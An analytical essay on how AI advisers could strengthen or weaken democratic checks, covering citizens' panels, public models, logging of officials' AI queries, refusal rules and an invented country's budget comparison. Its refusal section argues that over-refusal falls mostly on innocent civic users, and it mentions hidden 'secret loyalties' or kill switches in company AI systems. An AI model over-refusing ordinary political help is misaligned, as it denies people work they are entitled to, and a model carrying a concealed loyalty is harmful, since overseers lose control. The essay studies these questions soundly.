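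If the press got early access, the head of an AI company would decide which newspapers received its best model first, even though he is one of the people reporters should be watching. He might move a newspaper down the list because of an unfavourable story about him. Parliament could require companies to follow published criteria, or a lottery could choose among newsrooms that met them.

Who decides on the list matters as much as who is on it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process, such as a randomly selected citizens' panel. Applied to early access, it would look like this:

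- At level 0 the company chooses the newsrooms itself.
- At level 1 a panel advises it.
- At level 2 the panel writes the list, and the company has to follow it unless it uses a veto process fixed in advance.
- At level 3 the list is binding.
- At level 4 the company has also committed itself to a binding panel whenever some event occurs, such as a plan to give the president's office a stronger model.
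- At level 5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such panels.

Level 4 looks like the lowest level that would give much protection, because below it the company can avoid an inconvenient decision by not calling a panel. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale is risky if the panel is badly informed or easy to manipulate. Companies have so far given up much less control. Ovadya and colleagues describe how Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for a model, then used one clause from the exercise in a model it released. A panel also binds only the company, so a government can still order the company to cut someone off.

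### Public computing and public models

A state can pay for the computing power that AI advisers run on instead of buying subscriptions. South Korea is supplying its three groups with 512 advanced Nvidia processors this year, and 24tv.ua reports that the programme's 2027 budget is 250 billion won (about €155 million, or roughly €3 a person).

Spread that thinly, the money buys everyone a little help with everyday questions. A hundredth of it, divided among 100 newsrooms and watchdog groups, would give each about €15,500 a year, enough to have a model read a great many public contracts. The Brazilian audits suggest that this would do more for accountability than spreading the money thinly, because in Brazil a few people found the information and radio broadcast it to everyone else. But whoever awards the money can favour friendly newsrooms. A formula based on, say, the number of court reporters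 would give the government less room to do this than having a committee judge merit.

South Korea's programme is a public subsidy for models that companies still own. Switzerland has come closer to a public model. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose parameters, training data and methods anyone can inspect. A later government could stop paying for new versions, but it couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

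Quality is the main weakness of public and national models. Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial systems. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung Hoon, says his country's service reaches more than 90% of the performance of international commercial models, but *O țară pregătește un AI național gratuit* notes that no independent test has confirmed this. If ministers can buy the best foreign model while the public relies on a weaker domestic one, a scheme meant to spread advisers can still leave the public with worse advice than the government. Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, declined to take part in the South Korean service, partly because it would have had to use its rivals' models.

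### Reading the executive's questions

Logging gives the defenders information about the president's adviser instead of an adviser of their own. The provider would record what the president's staff asked, who asked it and how much computing power they used. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing such records with several trusted outsiders, and they want legislators from all major parties to have information about how AI is used in high-stakes settings. The public could see an edited version of the records where secrecy isn't needed.

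Reviewers wouldn't have to read every logged question. Suppose a president's office asks 10,000 questions a month, 20 of which belong to a plan to take over the election commission. If reviewers read a random 2%, they have a 33% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 in a month. If the planning continues for six months, the chance rises to 91%. Logging is therefore more likely to catch backsliding, which takes months of planning, than a coup that needs only one good answer. Reviewers also have to recognise that a question is part of a plan, which is hard if it is only about how long vacancies on public bodies usually last.

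Disclosing officials' questions to AI advisers also has a loophole, because an official with something to hide can use a private account or a downloaded model. The law could forbid this for government business, as some countries do with private email, and then using a hidden adviser would be evidence of wrongdoing. Disclosure might also hurt honest officials, because a minister who expects the opposition to read her questions may stop asking the ones that reveal her ignorance. Delaying disclosure by a year or two would help her, but it would also give a plotter time to carry out the plot.

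Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The answers caused little embarrassment, but the request established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot could be public records.

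Malta's government has been less open. When the opposition legislator Darren Carabott asked for a copy of the agreement with OpenAI, the minister refused to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott see it in confidence. According to Illum, the minister's reply didn't include the agreement's cost or each side's obligations. A confidential reading is better than none, but if Carabott found something alarming, he couldn't tell the public what it was, and other legislators would have only his word for it. A system for reviewing logs needs a way to publish serious findings without the government's permission.

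Logging should cover only those who hold executive power or run AI companies, because the same records of a judge's or reporter's questions would help a would-be autocrat. Government oversight of AI companies carries a similar risk. Hadshar told Qureshi that it may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the government to abuse its own. She gave audits for secret loyalties as another example. A well-meaning company might hide a way to disable its systems if a government misused them, and an audit that removed every hidden loyalty would remove that one too. Relying on such a safeguard would be dangerous, since outsiders couldn't tell it from a company's own plan to take over.

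### Advisers that refuse to help

All the policies discussed so far would be safer if a widely available adviser helped the defenders and refused to help a would-be autocrat. Claude's Constitution tells the model to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs and sets out three tests of legitimacy: whether someone is gaining power through a process widely seen as fair, whether the power will remain subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether they are acting openly. By late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode people's participation in civic processes.

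The clause on page 60, which would let the governing party fill seats on the election commission, shows how hard these judgments can be. Parliament would pass it by a lawful vote, so the process looks fair. It would weaken a check, but only if the party first blocked every compromise candidate. The government would publish the clause, but has hidden it deep in a long bill. An official who asked an adviser to draft it might say the purpose was to avoid vacancies, and an adviser that refused such requests would often be turning away an honest civil servant.

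Dissidents can also fail tests for secrecy or lawbreaking, because people who organise a protest under a harsh government often have to hide it and may be breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help break it, which would block many coups in a democracy. But they say their analysis of safeguards is specific to democratic countries. If a leader first passes a law against unauthorised gatherings, an adviser that follows this rule would refuse to help people organise one to oppose him.

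Plotters are also rare among users, so even an accurate rule would mostly refuse innocent people. Suppose a public adviser gets a million questions about political strategy, and 100 of them come from real plotters. If it refuses 90% of the plotters' questions and 2% of everyone else's, it refuses 90 questions from plotters and about 20,000 from innocent people, who therefore receive more than 99% of the refusals. Real models can refuse more than 2% of innocent requests, as Liu and colleagues showed when they tested American models on requests set in China.

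A refusal also hurts a small civic group, which may have nobody else to ask, more than it hurts a president, who can ask his lawyers or rephrase the question. It therefore seems better for a public adviser to give ordinary political advice and refuse only requests that show a clear intention to use force, fraud or unlawful orders.

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to decide cases where the rules are unclear, and find a danger in each. If the model follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain too much power, because they could have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it obeys a committee that interprets the rules, the committee could use it to seize power. If it interprets the rules itself, it may accept a loophole that no one foresaw. They most firmly recommend testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before relying on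 them.

Refusals might still stop some people. Davidson and colleagues argue that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. A president might ask an unrestricted model how to get his programme through, and learn that his best option was to sideline the courts and that he could plausibly deny doing it. He might never have considered this if the model wouldn't propose it. Refusals are less likely to stop a leader who has already made up his mind, because he can look for another model.

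Exempting governments from the rules that apply to public advisers can weaken accountability. Claude's Constitution applies to Anthropic's general-use models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The trade publication Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails on their chatbots for government users in unclassified settings, and that Anthropic refused. If so, the public's adviser may refuse to discuss how to get round a court while the executive's adviser explains it in detail. A policy designed for accountability would apply the strictest rules to the people with the most power to act on the advice.

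In February 2026, the US government couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms of service, but it could punish the company and use a competitor instead. This exposed a gap in Davidson and colleagues' argument that terms forbidding misuse should be hard to remove because a government can't change them alone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. That same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

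Accounts differ on whether the new terms were weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a government official, said they flowed from the principle of "all lawful use", as Reason (2026) reports. The limits would resemble those Anthropic had wanted on Altman's account, but might add little to existing law on Lewin's. A rule against helping with power grabs will likewise hold against a determined government only if most leading suppliers insist on it or a legislature writes it into law.

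### What advice needs beside it

The means to act on good advice often cost less to provide than the advice itself, but politicians have stronger reasons to withhold them. The first of these means is access to government records. An adviser can tell an opposition legislator that no vacancy on the election commission has lasted more than three weeks, and it can help her write a precise request for the emails of the officials who drafted the clause. But this help won't get her the emails if the ministry can simply refuse.

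A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, would change that. But if a subpoena needs a majority vote, a governing party that controls the legislature can block it. Germany partly solves this problem by allowing a quarter of the members of its federal parliament to force the creation of a committee of inquiry. A minority that can start an investigation gains far more from an AI adviser than one that can only give speeches about what the adviser found.

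Whistleblowers also need a safe way to hand over documents. Davidson and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. AI makes such protection more valuable because it helps reporters learn more from each leak. A newsroom that handles leaks needs an AI model that runs on its own machines, encrypted messaging with sources, and a law that protects its AI conversations as strongly as it protects reporters' notebooks.

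Suppliers and their other customers need legal protection too. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that military contractors and their partners be barred from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* reports the company's reply that by law the designation covers only the use of Claude in defence contracts. If Hegseth's broader ban held, a law firm with one military contract might have to stop using Claude even for a lawsuit against another ministry. A government could use such a ban to deprive its critics of a good adviser without naming them.

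Someone then has to check what the adviser finds. Suppose it flags 400 suspicious contracts and each takes two days to investigate. An audit office with three investigators would need 267 working days, which is more than a year. With ten, it would need 80 and could finish before an election. A better adviser would help by flagging fewer innocent contracts, but an office that spends its whole budget on the adviser will mostly produce a list of suspicions. It might also publish false ones, which would damage its credibility if it happened often.

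### Two packages for one country

An invented country shows how these choices fit together. It has ten million people, a governing party with a small majority, and courts and auditors that are still independent. Parliament wants to spend €30 million a year on advisers, or €3 a person, the same amount per person as in South Korea.

Under one proposal for a national subscription, the science ministry signs a contract with a single company, and everyone gets a good chatbot for a year at a time. Ministries use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and they keep their own logs.

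The other is a watchdog fund. It spends €3 million on models and computing power for 3,000 people who work for courts, auditors, party groups in parliament, newsrooms and civic organisations. Another €21 million pays for 300 more researchers and investigators at €70,000 each. The last €6 million pays for secure computers, a downloaded open-weight model and a team to review the executive's logs. Parliament commits the money for five years. A board with members from every party and the courts signs contracts with two companies. A quarter of legislators can issue a subpoena. The public keeps using whatever chatbots are on the market.

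Now the government introduces the bill with the clause on page 60. The chance that someone stops it is again the product of the probabilities of five steps, and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | No policy | National subscription | Watchdog fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the clause | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| They understand its purpose | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| They foresee the result | 50% | 70% | 80% |
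| They decide to respond | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| They have the means | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| The clause is stopped | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The subscription only slightly raises the chance that someone notices the clause, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about public administration bills. It does more to help people understand the clause once somebody has raised the alarm. The fund pays people to read every bill, and most of its remaining advantage comes from the subpoena and the investigators, not from a better adviser. Without its effect on the last two steps, the fund would stop the clause 9% of the time.

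Suppose next that the government prepares by cancelling what it can. It lets the subscriptions lapse, which returns the country's chance of stopping the clause to about 2%. It also frightens both of the fund's companies into leaving, so the fund's staff switch to the downloaded model. That model is worse, and the chances of success at the first three steps fall to 80%, 70% and 70%. The staff still have their salaries and the subpoena, and they stop the clause about 11% of the time.

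The fund works better against the clause, because professionals can stop it in parliament or in court. The subscription would work better against a referendum on letting the president stay for life, because everyone would hear about it and only voters could stop it. If 51% were in favour, the subscription would have to change the minds of just over one voter in a hundred. The fund's 3,000 people could only publish their findings and hope that radio stations picked them up.

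The fund also depends on institutions that a leader can capture. If the governing party already controlled the courts and auditors, the fund's staff might write excellent reports that nobody with authority acted on. With the table's other numbers unchanged, the fund stops the clause more often than the subscription only if the fund's users have at least an 18% chance of having the means to act. This comparison favours the subscription, because it ignores that the subscription's users would lose the courts too. The country would therefore do well to set up the fund early and to encourage citizens to download capable models before they need them. If it waits until the governing party controls the courts, the fund will be much less useful, and the party will probably choose its board.
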